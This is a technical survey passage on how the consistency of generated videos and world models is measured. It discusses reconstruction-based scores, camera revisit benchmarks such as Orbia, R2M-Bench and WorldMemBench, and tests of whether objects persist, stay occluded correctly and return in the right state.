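This score is a Chamfer distance that uses squared distances. If the new view fits the scene, the network can add it without changing the scene much, and the score stays low. If the view shows a table where the originals show a bare floor, the network has to distort the scene or add points in the wrong place, and the score rises.

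A correct view can also raise the score by showing surfaces that are missing from the original cloud. If the camera looks round a corner and sees a wall, each point on that wall might be 2 m from the nearest original point, which gives a squared distance of 4. If the wall makes up 5% of the new cloud, it adds 0.2 to GeoP. A copy of one of the original images adds almost nothing. The score is therefore best for comparing views from the same camera pose, after a separate check that the camera moved. Scoring a real photograph from that pose would show how much of the score comes from newly visible surfaces.

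Liu and colleagues compared four generators by letting a vision-language model request extra views before it answered spatial questions. These are the results with Kimi K2.5 as the vision-language model, on 200 questions from each of two parts of the MindCube benchmark.

| Source of extra views | Median GeoP | Correct, "Among" | Correct, "Around" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.157 | 52.0% | 71.0% |
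| SpatialEdit | 0.138 | 52.5% | 69.0% |
| SVC | 0.072 | 52.5% | 74.0% |
| SpatialASM's own generator | 0.099 | 68.0% | 80.5% |

SVC had the lowest GeoP, but SpatialASM's generator helped the most. Liu and colleagues think this is because their generator marks the new viewpoint's position in the original image, which makes the views easier to relate. Alternatively, SVC's views may have disturbed the reconstruction less because they showed less new content.

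GeoP was still useful for filtering bad views out of the training examples. With this filtering, a small model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 49.9%. The paper describes the score as a proxy that depends on the reconstruction network, which is true of every test in this section.

### When the reconstruction software is at fault

The main objection to all these tests is that their scores depend on the software as well as the video. Fan and Favaro warn that a simple reconstruction score mixes the generator's faults with those of the pose estimator and the reconstruction method. Repeated textures, shiny surfaces and large movements can make these tools fail, which raises the error even when the video is consistent.

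The software can also hide real errors. Höllein and Nießner do this on purpose to turn inconsistent videos into 3D worlds that people can explore. They use Depth Anything 3 to convert every frame into a point cloud, which produces the misaligned copies of surfaces. Their method then shifts the points of each frame by small, smoothly varying amounts until the copies merge. Finally, it fits a Gaussian scene to the frames, but bends the scene to match each frame's distortions before comparing the two. This produces a sharp, consistent 3D world even though the original frames were inconsistent.

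A clean 3D scene made from a video therefore does not prove that the video was consistent. The evaluator also has to know how much the reconstruction method could bend the scene. But the same work supports the tests, because Depth Anything 3 left the errors in the frames visible. Höllein and Nießner explain that such networks learn from real or simulated images and cannot correct a generator's drift, so it appears as doubled surfaces.

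Fan and Favaro measure the effect of this freedom by comparing two reconstructions. After VGGT has estimated the cameras, they fit a flexible Gaussian scene whose parts may move, turn and change size over time. They then take the median over time to get a static scene, and render both from the same cameras. If $E$ is the LPIPS error against the video, the gap is

$$\Delta = E_{\text{static}} - E_{\text{flexible}}.$$

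The flexible scene can let the growing chair grow, but the static scene fixes it at its middle size, which is 22% too large at the start and 18% too small after 20 steps, so the gap between their fits is wide. If both scenes fit badly, the cameras or the reconstruction method may be to blame. The researchers also compare the optical flow in the video with that in the static rendering, and report how much the picture moves, because a nearly frozen clip also has a small gap. To see how the measures respond to known faults, they freeze, zoom, warp or repaint real footage and apply the measures to it.

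Another response is to run trustworthy videos through the same software. *RoboPhys-3D* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for videos of robot arms handling objects. It uses four methods to reconstruct 5,000 reference videos from a simulator, and processes the generated videos in the same way. It then compares each generated video's reconstruction with the reconstruction of its reference instead of with the raw reference. Faults that a method adds to both should largely cancel, and using four methods makes it less likely that one method's blind spot decides the result.

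Cosmos 3, the best of the four models tested, scored 0.633 out of 1 on a summary of the measures most closely linked to success at the robot's task. The reference videos, which are correct, scored only about 0.68, so Cosmos 3 reached 92.7% of their score. Its shortfall from 1 therefore comes mostly from the measurements, which readers couldn't tell without the reference score.

This correction is not exact, because reconstruction methods may behave differently on faulty input. A pose estimator that is accurate on real footage can fail when the walls of a generated room bend, and one bad pose then spoils the rendering of surfaces that the generator drew correctly. A flaw in the video still causes the low score, but the score overstates how much of the scene is wrong.

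A generator trained on a reconstruction score may learn to improve the score from that particular network without making its scenes more consistent. Du and colleagues therefore trained with VGGT and evaluated with Depth Anything 3. For text-to-video, the scene-level error measured with Depth Anything 3 fell from 0.445 to 0.422, so the gain was not specific to VGGT. However, two networks can share a weakness if they were trained on similar images.

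## Leaving a place and returning to it

When the camera returns to a place, the evaluator can compare two views of the same surfaces from several seconds or more apart. This can expose slow drift, such as a corridor that gradually widens.

When the camera returns to a place, anything visible in the input photograph, such as a sofa, should match the photograph, while a hallway that the photograph doesn't show should match the version the model first generated.

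Lu and colleagues compare return views with both the input image and content generated earlier in the video, and the models rank differently on the two tests. Gen3C scored 81.24 for matching the input image when the camera came back to its starting pose, almost 15 points more than the next world model, AlayaWorld. On generated-content persistence, Gen3C ranked fourth and AlayaWorld tenth. Matching the input image may be easier because a model can keep that image available for the whole video, while it has to store generated content as it goes.

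Using a model's own first rendering as the reference has the same weakness as the reconstruction scores, because output with little detail is easy to match. On PSNR between visits from the same pose, ABot-World scored 46.29, better than the 43.68 of SolarWM-H3, the leader on persistence overall. On LPIPS, which is more sensitive to texture, ABot-World scored 20.84 and SolarWM-H3 scored 47.45.

### Comparing surfaces from a slightly different position

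The camera in a generated video rarely returns to exactly the pose it left, and a shift of just 10 cm can spoil a pixel-by-pixel comparison even when the model has preserved the whole scene.

Lu and colleagues therefore match the surfaces by reprojecting the view from the first visit into the second camera. They then compare the reprojected DINO features and depth with those of the second view. They also compare the two views directly, and the direct and 3D comparisons each count for half of the score.

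The projection can miss a new object. Suppose the first visit shows a bare hallway wall 4 m away, and on the return a wardrobe stands against it, with its front 3.4 m from the camera. The wall points behind it are now 18% farther from the camera than its front. Under the 10% tolerance that *Orbia* uses in its other depth test, they would count as hidden and be excluded, so the comparison would show no error.

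A further measure, surface agreement, can catch the wardrobe. It turns both depth maps into point clouds and counts the points that have a partner in the other cloud. Let $p$ be the share of first-visit points with a second-visit point within a distance $\tau$, and $r$ the share of second-visit points with a first-visit point that close. The score is

$$F = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

The distance $\tau$ is normally 5% of the median depth, or 20 cm if the median depth here is 4 m. If the wardrobe fills a fifth of the view, about a fifth of the points in each cloud have no match in the other cloud, so $F$ is about 0.8. Repainting the hallway would not change $F$, so the evaluator still needs the appearance comparison.

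Lyra2 was best on several of the appearance comparisons, HY-WorldPlay on reprojected depth, and SolarWM-H3 on surface agreement, though it scored only 59.54 out of 100. If $p$ and $r$ were equal, that score would mean about 40% of the points had no partner, although errors in the estimated depth account for some of these.

### Choosing the route

The simplest route is a palindrome, in which the camera goes out and retraces its path. Revisit-Bench, the test set in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), consists of palindromes built from real footage of 300 static scenes. Each test video has 81 frames, numbered 0 to 80. On the "far" path, the camera turns round at frame 40 and returns to the start at frame 80. On the "near" path, it turns round at frame 24, returns to the start at frame 48 and then moves forward again for 32 frames. Every camera pose comes from the original footage, so each has a real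 frame for comparison.

The extra 32 frames make it possible to detect a model that returns to the start and stops there. The camera repeats its outward path for the first 24 frames and goes further than before for the last eight, so a model cannot finish the video by replaying earlier frames. However, the main score compares only the return frame with the input image. A model that never moved the camera would score perfectly, so evaluators also have to consider the separate score for camera accuracy. Across ten systems, average PSNR on the return ranged from 13.8 to 17.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 20% down to 14% of the brightness range. The highest score came from one of the researchers' own systems.

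The camera also has to stay away for longer than the stretch of video that the model can still access directly. *ReWorld* (2026) also uses palindromes, and measures their length in latents, the compressed units in which these models process video. Its shortest palindrome has at most 47 latents between a view and its return. LingBot-World keeps the last 52 latents in its context, so the starting view is still available when the camera returns. *ReWorld* treats this shortest palindrome as a sanity check and tests its own models at up to 384 latents.

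*Addressable Memory for Video World Models* introduces LoopBench, a benchmark that varies the camera's route between leaving a place and returning to it. Each route is a sequence of places. The camera visits one other place in A-B-A, two in A-B-C-A, and three in A-B-C-D-A. In A-B-A-B-A it returns to A twice, and in A-B-C-B-A it passes B again on the way back. Comparing A-B-C-A with A-B-C-D-A shows the effect of a longer detour, while A-B-A-B-A tests whether the model still reproduces a place after a second absence. Matrix-Game 2 began to lose scene structure after a few seconds when its memory held only recent frames. A memory of the same size that also kept traces of older frames raised its average DINO similarity on return by 32.6%.

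All these routes can end at a view the model has already generated, so a model may be able to pass by reusing stored images. Si and colleagues also test returns from a new position. In one version, the camera sees an object from position A, moves to position B while the object is out of view, and then turns until the object reappears. The model then has to draw the object at a different size, from a different side and with different things in front of it. Models generally did worse on returns to new views than on returns to views already seen, where the camera turns back or completes a full circle. This suggests that some of the success on ordinary revisits comes from recalling images rather than the layout of the place.

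### When the video hardly changes

A near-static video scores well on a return test because all its frames look alike, including the first and last.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this by comparing each return with other frame pairs from the same video. They use three kinds of pair:

- A revisit pair consists of two frames whose requested camera poses nearly coincide, at least a fifth of the video apart.
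- A baseline pair is about as far apart in time, but neither frame is close to a revisit.
- A short-range pair is at most about nine frames apart, in videos of roughly 481 frames.

Let $s_{\text{rev}}$, $s_{\text{base}}$ and $s_{\text{short}}$ be the average similarity of each kind, on any measure where higher means more similar. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{MG} = s_{\text{rev}} - s_{\text{base}}, \qquad \mathrm{NMR} = \frac{s_{\text{rev}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{short}} - s_{\text{base}} + \epsilon}.$$

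MG stands for MemoryGain and NMR for Normalized Memory Ratio, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An NMR of 0 means the view on return is no more similar to the first visit than any two frames that far apart, and an NMR of 1 means it is as similar as frames a moment apart.

The following invented numbers show how the scores behave for three videos.

| | Camera hardly moves | Camera moves, place survives | Camera moves, place is lost |
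|---|---|---|---|
| Revisit similarity | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Baseline similarity | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Short-range similarity | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MG | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| NMR | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The near-static video ranks first on revisit similarity alone, but the second video ranks first on both corrected scores. NMR is also too sensitive to small changes in similarity when its denominator is small. The near-static video's denominator is only 0.05, so raising its revisit similarity from 0.95 to 0.97 would double its NMR to 0.80. Gu and colleagues therefore advise reading NMR together with MG and the size of the denominator.

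Actual videos from the model DreamX-World-Memo show the same effect. Those with little motion had a DINO similarity of 0.916 on return, compared with 0.691 for those with a lot of motion. Their baselines were 0.861 and 0.620, so the gain over the baseline was slightly larger for the videos with more motion (0.071 against 0.055).

The benchmark combines 100 starting images with three routes: straight out and back, a move followed by turns, and a closed loop. It applies the formulas to 11 measures in five groups: appearance, whether the place is recognisable, objects, local geometry and a judge's rating. The table gives the overall NMR and the average rank of each of the seven models, first by uncorrected similarity and then by NMR. Motion is how far the picture shifts, on average, between neighbouring frames.

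| Model | Overall NMR | Rank, uncorrected | Rank, NMR | Motion (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamX-World-Memo | 0.706 | 2.10 | 1.17 | 2.17 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.485 | 1.30 | 2.03 | 1.04 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.403 | 3.40 | 3.07 | 2.20 |
| Lyra-2 | 0.310 | 3.27 | 3.73 | 2.03 |
| LingBot-World-2-Fast | 0.141 | 5.37 | 6.27 | 2.48 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | 0.100 | 6.10 | 5.27 | 2.70 |
| SANA-WM | 0.016 | 6.47 | 6.47 | 1.31 |

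HY-WorldPlay ranked best before the correction but also moved the least. After the correction, it ranked below DreamX-World-Memo, which moved about twice as much. The correction is meant to have this effect, but the team that designed the benchmark also built DreamX-World-Memo, so it would be good for an outside group to repeat the comparison. DreamX-World-Memo's lead also depends on the route. It was strongest on the first two routes and much weaker on closed loops, where HY-WorldPlay held up comparatively well.

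WonderWorld, which renders its views from an explicit 3D scene, reached an NMR of 1.51. A value above 1 makes sense for such a system because the picture can be practically identical when the camera returns to the same pose, while camera movement makes frames a moment apart differ slightly.

The correction reduced the influence of motion. The rank correlation between uncorrected similarity and the amount of motion, computed within each model and then averaged, was −0.207, so slower videos tended to score higher. For NMR, the corrected score, the correlation was 0.072.

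It's less clear that NMR better matches people's judgments of consistency. Six annotators rated 210 videos, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.594 with uncorrected similarity and 0.547 with overall NMR. Part of this difference may arise because people are also more lenient towards slow videos, but uncorrected similarity still had the higher correlation, 0.221 against 0.106, after the researchers adjusted for motion, camera control and route. Both figures are low, partly because the annotators often disagreed.

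One reported value also looks odd. Compressing the high-motion videos left the DINO gain at 0.071, but NMR fell from 0.42 to 0.22. NMR's denominator must have nearly doubled, which mild compression should not cause, so either the ratio is unstable here or one of the figures is wrong. It is safest to publish the three similarities alongside the scores, so readers can see whether a high NMR comes from a good return or a small denominator.

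### Longer absences and repeated returns

Generated content survives a short absence much better than a long one. On *Orbia*'s forward-backward paths, Lu and colleagues found that world models averaged 66.21 in short videos but only 40.96 in minute-long ones. Text- and image-to-video models dropped by a similar amount, scoring 67.74 in short videos and 44.58 in long ones. Across all six paths and both groups of models, the drop was roughly 15 to 27 points.

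Time is probably not the only cause. In the long versions, the camera also travels further before it returns, and on yaw paths it turns through 180° to 300°. The model has to generate and keep more content, so it has more chances to lose track of the camera's position. To isolate the effect of time, an evaluator could have the camera wait in the hallway for different periods and then return by the same path.

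When a long video returns to a place several times, the measured error depends on which earlier visit each return is compared with. If a table is 5 cm further to the left on each of three returns, comparing each visit with the one before gives an error of 5 cm every time, while comparing with the first visit gives 5, 10 and 15 cm. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the initial views as the reference throughout. It has 200 cases with people, objects and surroundings that should stay the same, and another 60 with events that should continue while out of view.

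Their camera either walks round a square or turns in place. On the route LRLR it turns left and back to the start twice, and on LRLRLR three times. On LRUD it turns left and back once, then up and back once. Across nine models, quality declined over successive returns. The decline remained when the researchers counted only returns on which the camera had reached the right pose, so poor camera control cannot explain all of it. One successful return is therefore weak evidence that the place will still be the same on the next return.

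Switching the camera motion from left-right to up-down lowered a score for the visible surroundings by a further 0.152. The cause is uncertain. Up-down motion brings different surfaces into view, and models may also have seen less training video in which the camera tilts.

For people and objects, Zhou and colleagues compare features inside the outline of each target and use the best match among the initial views. To compare object shapes, they crop each outline, scale it to a common size, centre it and measure the overlap. This makes the score tolerant of small camera errors, but a chair that comes back twice as large or on the other side of the room can still get a perfect shape score. An evaluator therefore needs to measure size and position separately.

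HY-WorldPlay led on all seven measures of static memory, but it started only 31.7% of the events that should have happened. A model that tends to keep everything frozen has an advantage in tests of returning to static scenes, regardless of how its camera moves.

### Forgetting or missing the target

If the return doesn't match the first visit, the model may have lost the content, or the camera may be pointing somewhere else. *WorldRoamBench* criticises two earlier benchmarks, MIND and iWorld-Bench, for not separating these causes. Both compare frame $t$ of a there-and-back video of length $T$ with frame $T-t$, which assumes that the camera exactly mirrored its outward path. Suppose the camera turns 45° on the way out but only 30° on the way back. It ends up pointing 15° away from its starting direction. With a focal length of 640 pixels, this shifts the centre of the picture by about 170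 pixels, so even a model that preserved the scene perfectly would get a bad score.

Such failures are common in image editors. In EgoGenEval's there-and-back cycles, Long and colleagues found that the share of near-static outputs rose from 37.4% on the outward step to 66.3% on the return. If the camera turns 20° and then stays put, the last image still shows the second view, and the model seems to have forgotten the room. If the camera turns only 2° and then stays put, the last image almost matches the first, and the model seems to have remembered the room very well.

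One possible cause is that the return step starts from the model's own output instead of a real photograph. Evaluators could test this by starting the return step from the true second view and checking whether the camera moves more often. Even if the camera moved perfectly, these cycles would be a weak test of memory, because a model that receives only its last output must reinvent whatever left the frame on the first step.

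For videos, an evaluator can estimate where the camera actually went and interpret the return accordingly.

| What the camera did | What the return shows | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Never left the region | Same content | No evidence about memory |
| Left and came back | Same content | The content survived |
| Left and came back | Different content | The model lost the content |
| Left and stopped short | Same content where the views overlap | Control error, with no sign of forgetting |
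| Left and ended elsewhere | No shared surfaces | No evidence about memory |

The last row is easy to get wrong because WorldMemBench scores a return as zero if the software cannot find the target there, so a person just outside the frame counts as forgotten. It is therefore important to report camera accuracy separately, as Zhou and colleagues do, and to include results for only the returns that reached the right pose.

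Pose estimation software locates the camera partly by matching surfaces that appeared earlier in the video. If the model has replaced the room, those surfaces are gone, so the estimate may be wrong in the cases where the model has preserved the least of the scene. Estimating poses over the whole video helps, because the frames in between connect the two visits, but small errors add up over those frames.

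*WorldRoamBench* measures how much of the visited scene the model preserved by finding where the camera turned and reconstructing point clouds from the frames around those turns, rather than relying on a single pair of frames. Its videos last 10 to 60 seconds, and memory declined more sharply with length than visual quality or action accuracy did.

Orbia's results also suggest that camera control and persistence are partly separate problems. In short videos, world models with better camera control tended to have better persistence, with a rank correlation of 0.53. In minute-long videos, the correlation was only 0.22. But camera control also fell during the minute, by an average of 27 points between the first and last five seconds for five leading world models. Some of the drop in persistence in long videos may therefore come from cameras that missed the place they should have returned to.

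The Continued Rollout test by Si and colleagues removes most of the opportunity for such errors. Every model receives the same correct video of the journey so far, rendered in a game engine, and generates only the short final turn. On a full circle, for example, the model receives the first 270° and generates the last 90°. The evaluation software compares the last generated frame with the true one. If the return should end at a view already seen, the software may choose a slightly earlier or later true frame that fits the generated viewpoint better, which reduces the penalty for a turn that falls a little short. It excludes frames near the start of the turn, so a model cannot improve its score by standing still.

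In the second test, Full Rollout, the model generates the whole journey itself. Comparing the two tests helps locate the fault. If a model does well when given the correct video but badly on its own, it can use past views but drifts or goes astray before it needs them. If it fails even with the correct video, it either cannot retrieve the earlier views or cannot use them from the new pose.

Some models showed markedly different strengths and weaknesses on the two tests, so a ranking based on complete journeys does not measure memory alone. This comparison covers the six open models. The researchers ran only the full test on Genie 3 and Happy Oyster, which they used through web services, so those results combine memory with camera control and drift.

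## Checking object identity and occlusion

A score averaged over the whole frame barely changes when one object disappears. Suppose a lamp fills 5% of the picture and vanishes, so that its area scores 0, while the rest of the frame scores 0.95. The average is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0 \approx 0.90,$$

compared with 0.95 if the lamp had survived. A slight blur over the whole picture could cost just as much, but someone who walks back into the room is far more likely to notice the missing lamp.

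The lamp is about as large as the median anchor in *Orbia*, which fills 5.2% of the input image. Lu and colleagues therefore score each anchor inside its own outline, using the same image measures as for the whole scene, and the anchors make up half of the appearance score. There are 859 anchors in 720 cases, so most cases have only one. If the lamp were the only anchor and scored zero when it disappeared, the appearance score would fall from 0.95 to about 0.45. The actual drop would be smaller because the bare wall where the lamp stood would still score above zero for similarity.

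They also score the depth of each anchor, but rescale the generated depth only once for the whole scene. If the room is correct and the lamp stands 3 m away instead of 2 m, the lamp's depth error is 50%. Rescaling the lamp separately would reduce this error to zero.

For another anchor score, Lu and colleagues use software to track each object through the early part of the video, and they compare its DINO features at four moments with those in the input image. They skip any moment at which the software finds too little of the object to measure. If the lamp is intact at the first moment and gone at the other three, only the first counts and the score stays high, so the loss has to show up in the comparisons inside fixed outlines.

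These tracking scores ranged from 79 to 94 out of 100 across the 27 models, while scores for matching the input image when the camera returned ranged from 40 to 81. The two world models with the best tracking scores, Cosmos3-Nano and HY-WorldPlay, ranked 18th and 16th of 19 in camera control. An object seen from nearly the same side keeps nearly the same features, so these two models may lead partly because their cameras moved too little.

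### Which objects the new view should show

When the camera moves, a correct generator has to change which objects are visible. For example, a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels faces a tall cabinet 2 m away. A plant and a vase stand 4 m away, and the cabinet hides the vase. The camera then moves 0.4 m to the right without turning. The cabinet shifts 100 pixels to the left by the parallax formula, and the plant and vase shift 50 pixels. The table gives horizontal positions in pixels from the centre of the image.

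| Object | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | −75 to 75 | −175 to −25 | visible in both views |
| Plant | −110 to −90 | −160 to −140 | now hidden behind the cabinet |
| Vase | 40 to 60 | −10 to 10 | now visible |

The correct second view shows the cabinet but not the plant. A test that checks only whether every object in the input is still visible would fail this view and pass a generator that pasted the plant in front of the cabinet.

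The input image never showed the vase, so the generator may draw a vase, a pile of books or a bare wall in its place. At a distance of 4 m, new content may appear only in the strip between −25 and 25 that the cabinet used to cover and in a strip 50 pixels wide at the right edge of the frame. The first view determines everything else at that distance.

An evaluator can tell whether the plant is hidden or lost by projecting its known position into the new view and comparing depths. The plant should be at pixel −150, 4 m away.

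- If the surface visible there is 2 m away, something stands in front of the plant, so its absence is correct.
- If the visible surface is 6 m away, the camera is looking straight through the place where the plant should be, so the generator has lost it.
- If the visible surface is 4 m away, something is in the right place, and the evaluator still has to check that it is the plant.

An object can also be legitimately absent because it lies outside the frame or behind the camera.

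If the generator invents an obstacle in front of the plant, the plant would count as hidden, as with the wardrobe in the hallway. The evaluator must therefore also check that the object in front was there before or could have come into view with the movement. Even when the plant is hidden by a cabinet that belongs there, that view gives no evidence that the plant still exists, so the evaluator needs a later view in which the plant should be visible.

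A system that stores a 3D world can compute object identity and occlusion exactly. *WorldWeave* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives every object a permanent identity and a position. For each pixel of a requested view, it finds the nearest surface along the line of sight and the object that surface belongs to. But the video generator receives only the resulting depth maps, with optional text or reference images for style. The stored world therefore determines which building hides which, but a building's colour can still change between visits.

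### Counting and matching the objects

EgoGenEval's Scene State Preservation score compares the objects in a generated image with those in a real photograph of the target view. Long and colleagues first run a detector on both images with the same list of labels, which covers 36 kinds of indoor object and a few items specific to the photograph. They then use a vision-language model to find likely matches between the objects in the two images, and compare DINO features to help reject false matches.

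An object counts as a target only if it is visible in both the real target photograph and at least one input photograph. Long and colleagues determine this from the real camera poses and depth. If a plant is hidden in the target view, for example, the generator is not penalized for leaving it out.

Let $G$ be the number of target objects, $P$ the number of objects detected in the generated image, and $M$ the number of matches. The retention score is

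$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{G+P}.$$

With 8 target objects, 7 detected objects and 6 matches, the score is $12/15 = 0.80$. Two target objects are missing, and one detected object matches nothing. A model that keeps all 8 and adds 4 more also scores $16/20 = 0.80$, so losses and additions are worth reporting separately. Long and colleagues describe no exemption for objects that a model legitimately invents in a newly revealed corner, so these probably lower its score.

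The second part of the score measures how the objects are arranged. For each pair, it takes the cosine of the angle between the real and generated directions from one object to the other in the image. If the lamp should be directly to the right of the sofa, a lamp to the upper right at 45° gets 0.71, and a lamp directly above or to the left gets 0. A separate term for each object's position is lenient. In a 1,280 by 720 pixel image, an object drawn 147 pixels from its correct place still gets 0.9.

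The arrangement also includes depth order. For each pair of objects whose real depths differ by more than 3%, the test checks whether the same object is nearer in the generated image. The unknown scale of estimated depth doesn't affect the result, because the test uses only the order of the depths. However, a badly flattened room can also pass. If a table at 2 m and a bookcase at 5 m become a table at 2.8 m and a bookcase at 3 m, the order is still right.

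Long and colleagues take each object's depth to be the median depth in the central part of a rectangular box around it. A thin floor lamp fills little of its box, so the median may be the depth of the wall behind it. Object outlines like those in *Orbia* would avoid this error.

The third part compares the appearance of matched objects. DINO similarity makes up 30% of it, and the rest comes from structure, edges, sharpness, colour and shape. The final score is the average of retention, arrangement and appearance.

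Missing objects lower all three parts. In the example with 8 targets and 6 matches, the total would be 0.73 even if the generator drew the 6 matched objects perfectly. Retention would be 0.80, appearance would be at most 6/8, or 0.75, and arrangement would be at most about 0.64, because only 15 of the 28 pairs of target objects have both members present.

### What the object scores show

For comparison, the real target photograph scores 0.90 instead of 1 because the detector and the matching make mistakes. A similar-looking photograph of a different scene scores 0.215, probably because many rooms contain chairs and tables in similar places. Emu3.5, one of the 16 ranked models, averaged 0.21, so by this measure its outputs preserved the scene no better than a photograph of a different scene.

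A wrong camera position also lowers the score, because it brings the wrong objects into view. To see how much this matters, Long and colleagues selected the outputs that came close to the correct camera pose. Only 418 of 36,240 outputs met their strictest limits, which were within 10° of the correct rotation and 0.2 m of the correct movement. These outputs averaged 0.60, compared with 0.51 for all outputs. The comparison is not controlled, since accurate poses may be more common on easy requests. But 0.60 is still far below 0.90, which suggests that the models lose or alter objects even when the camera is in the right place.

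Extra photographs of the scene help models include objects that the current view does not show. In a test of seven models with two to four input photographs, outputs contained 63% to 65% of the target objects visible only in an additional photograph, compared with 71% to 74% of those visible in the current view.

All 16 models scored lower on three-step chains than on single steps. The table shows four of them.

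| Model | Retention, single step | Retention, chain | Arrangement, single step | Arrangement, chain | Appearance, single step | Appearance, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Kling-2.1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

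Single steps hardly distinguish the better models, so a tester choosing between them learns much more from chains. Eight of these models had total scores between 0.60 and 0.66 on single steps, but the same eight ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 on chains.

Scores fell by an average of 0.164 from single steps to chains. Part of this drop comes from the chain formula, which averages the mean of the three steps with the worst step so that one bad view counts more heavily. In the Gemini-3-Pro-Image example, the steps scored 0.61, 0.40 and 0.15. Their mean is 0.39, but the chain scores 0.27 if the last step is the worst in all three parts of the score. With plain averaging, the average drop across models shrinks to 0.079. Even the real target photographs score about 0.05 lower on chains than on single steps under the official formula, so a perfect generator would also seem to decline slightly.

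The worst-step formula also affects the comparison with camera motion. Long and colleagues use plain averaging for the motion score, which fell by only 0.059. When they applied the worst-step formula to both scores, the motion score fell by 0.183, slightly more than scene preservation. The chains therefore show that scene preservation and camera control both decline, but not that scene preservation declines faster.

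Models also retained more of the objects that look larger in the picture, keeping 60.4% of small ones, 63.5% of medium ones and 69.6% of large ones. Once matched, small objects were placed and drawn about as well as large ones. Some of the gap may come from the detector, since a small object that it misses counts as lost even if the generator drew it. As errors accumulated over the three steps of a chain, retention fell by nearly the same amount for large furniture (0.195) and small portable things (0.191).

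### The same object or a similar one

An online shop needs a product video to show the particular ring it sells, and a detector that reports a ring in the picture doesn't confirm that. *ConsID-Gen*, by Wu, Mishra and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for testing this, ConsIDVid-Bench. A model receives a picture of one object and a written instruction, such as to pan slowly around it, and has to produce a video in which the object's shape and texture stay the same. The benchmark's videos come from public collections of filmed objects and from product clips on e-commerce sites.

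No single measure covers identity, so Wu and colleagues use several. They reconstruct the object in 3D from the input and from the generated views, then compare the shapes by Chamfer distance. This can detect a change in shape, such as a round stone becoming oval, but not a change in color. MEt3R and DINO similarity on the segmented object compare appearance, but they can miss a change in shape, such as a bent band. A fourth measure compares the content of whole videos, so it is less informative about a small object.

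The paper's model, ConsID-Gen, receives two more photographs of the object from other angles. The paper reports that it improved MEt3R by 30.2% on the product videos and Chamfer distance by 7.26% on the public ones. Extra photographs reduce how much the model has to invent, which matters to a shop that needs the video to match the real back of its ring.

Wu and colleagues also found that models keep a subject more consistent when they start from text alone than when they start from a picture. On an automatic measure of subject consistency, Wan 2.1 scored 96.72 from text and 91.84 from a picture. They attribute the difference to the way these models combine the picture with the text. Another possible reason is that a model starting from text can choose an object that is easy to draw, while one starting from a picture may have to reproduce details such as intricate metalwork.

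### Objects that change while out of view

If an object moves or changes, showing it exactly as it was when the camera returns can be a mistake. An ice cube should be smaller after a minute, and a pedestrian should be further down the street. The generator is correct only if the object is still there, is the same one, and is in the right new condition.

*MemoBench*, from June 2026, tests this with 360 recorded clips. In each clip, the target undergoes some process in view, leaves the frame while the process continues, and then comes back into view. In the 196 simulated clips, made in a game engine, the observer turns away from an animated target and later sees it again. The other 164 clips are real recordings of 30 physical processes that game engines reproduce poorly, such as pouring powder. The camera pans away and back without changing position. Every clip therefore shows how the target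 actually looked when it came back into view.

The researchers tested ten models. Each received the first frame and a text description, and some also received the camera path. No model reliably preserved objects that went out of view.

The benchmark's Object Reappearance Score covers the frames after the target should have returned. In each of these frames, the segmentation model SAM 3 searches for the object by its text description and gives a confidence $p_i$ if it finds a match of reasonable size. A frame without a match counts as $p_i = 0$, and the score is the average over all $n_R$ frames:

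$$S = \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{i} p_i.$$

Suppose there are 40 such frames. An object found in 30 of them with an average confidence of 0.8 scores 0.60, and so does an object found in all 40 with an average confidence of 0.6. The first object is missing from a quarter of the frames, while the second is always there but hard to recognise, so evaluators should also report the share of frames with a detection.

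The score measures whether an object is present, not whether it is the same object or in the right condition. If the description is "mug", a red mug that comes back blue can get full marks. An ice cube that should have melted while out of view can also get full marks if it comes back unmelted.

A separate identity score compares DINO features of the later frames with those of the first frame, using only the 40% of image patches that match best. The researchers chose these patches to focus on the foreground object. But if the object fills 5% of the frame, the best-matching patches may all belong to the wall and floor, and the object could change completely without affecting the score.

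The benchmark relies mostly on a vision-language judge to assess the object's condition. The judge answers yes-or-no questions about each clip, and one of the four groups of questions covers whether the object kept its identity, path and condition while it was out of view. The judge's reliability on such questions has to be tested separately. The benchmark also compares generated frames with the real recording pixel by pixel, but a clip in which ice melts slightly faster than in the recording would lose points even though it isn't wrong.

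A near-static video is also a problem here. If the camera never turns away, the object stays in view and SAM 3 finds it in every frame. The benchmark handles this with its camera score, which is 0 if the camera stays still when it should turn 90° away and come back.

### Lost, frozen and two other failures

*World Observer* (Choi, Chung et al., 2026) distinguishes four ways in which a generator can mishandle a moving object that should leave the view and return. For example, if a cyclist rides to the right at 5 m/s while the camera looks away for two seconds, the cyclist should be 10 m further along the street when the camera turns back. The table describes each failure and how the cyclist would do on the Object Reappearance Score.

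| Failure | What the video shows | Object Reappearance Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-locked | The cyclist stays in the picture while the camera turns | high |
| Lost | The cyclist is gone when the camera returns | low |
| Frozen | The cyclist is still where the camera left them | high |
| Impostor | The cyclist returns in a believable but wrong state, such as 10 m in the other direction | high |

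An impostor in this sense can be a different cyclist or the same cyclist with the wrong history. A test that checks only whether a cyclist is present would detect a missing cyclist but not an impostor of either kind.

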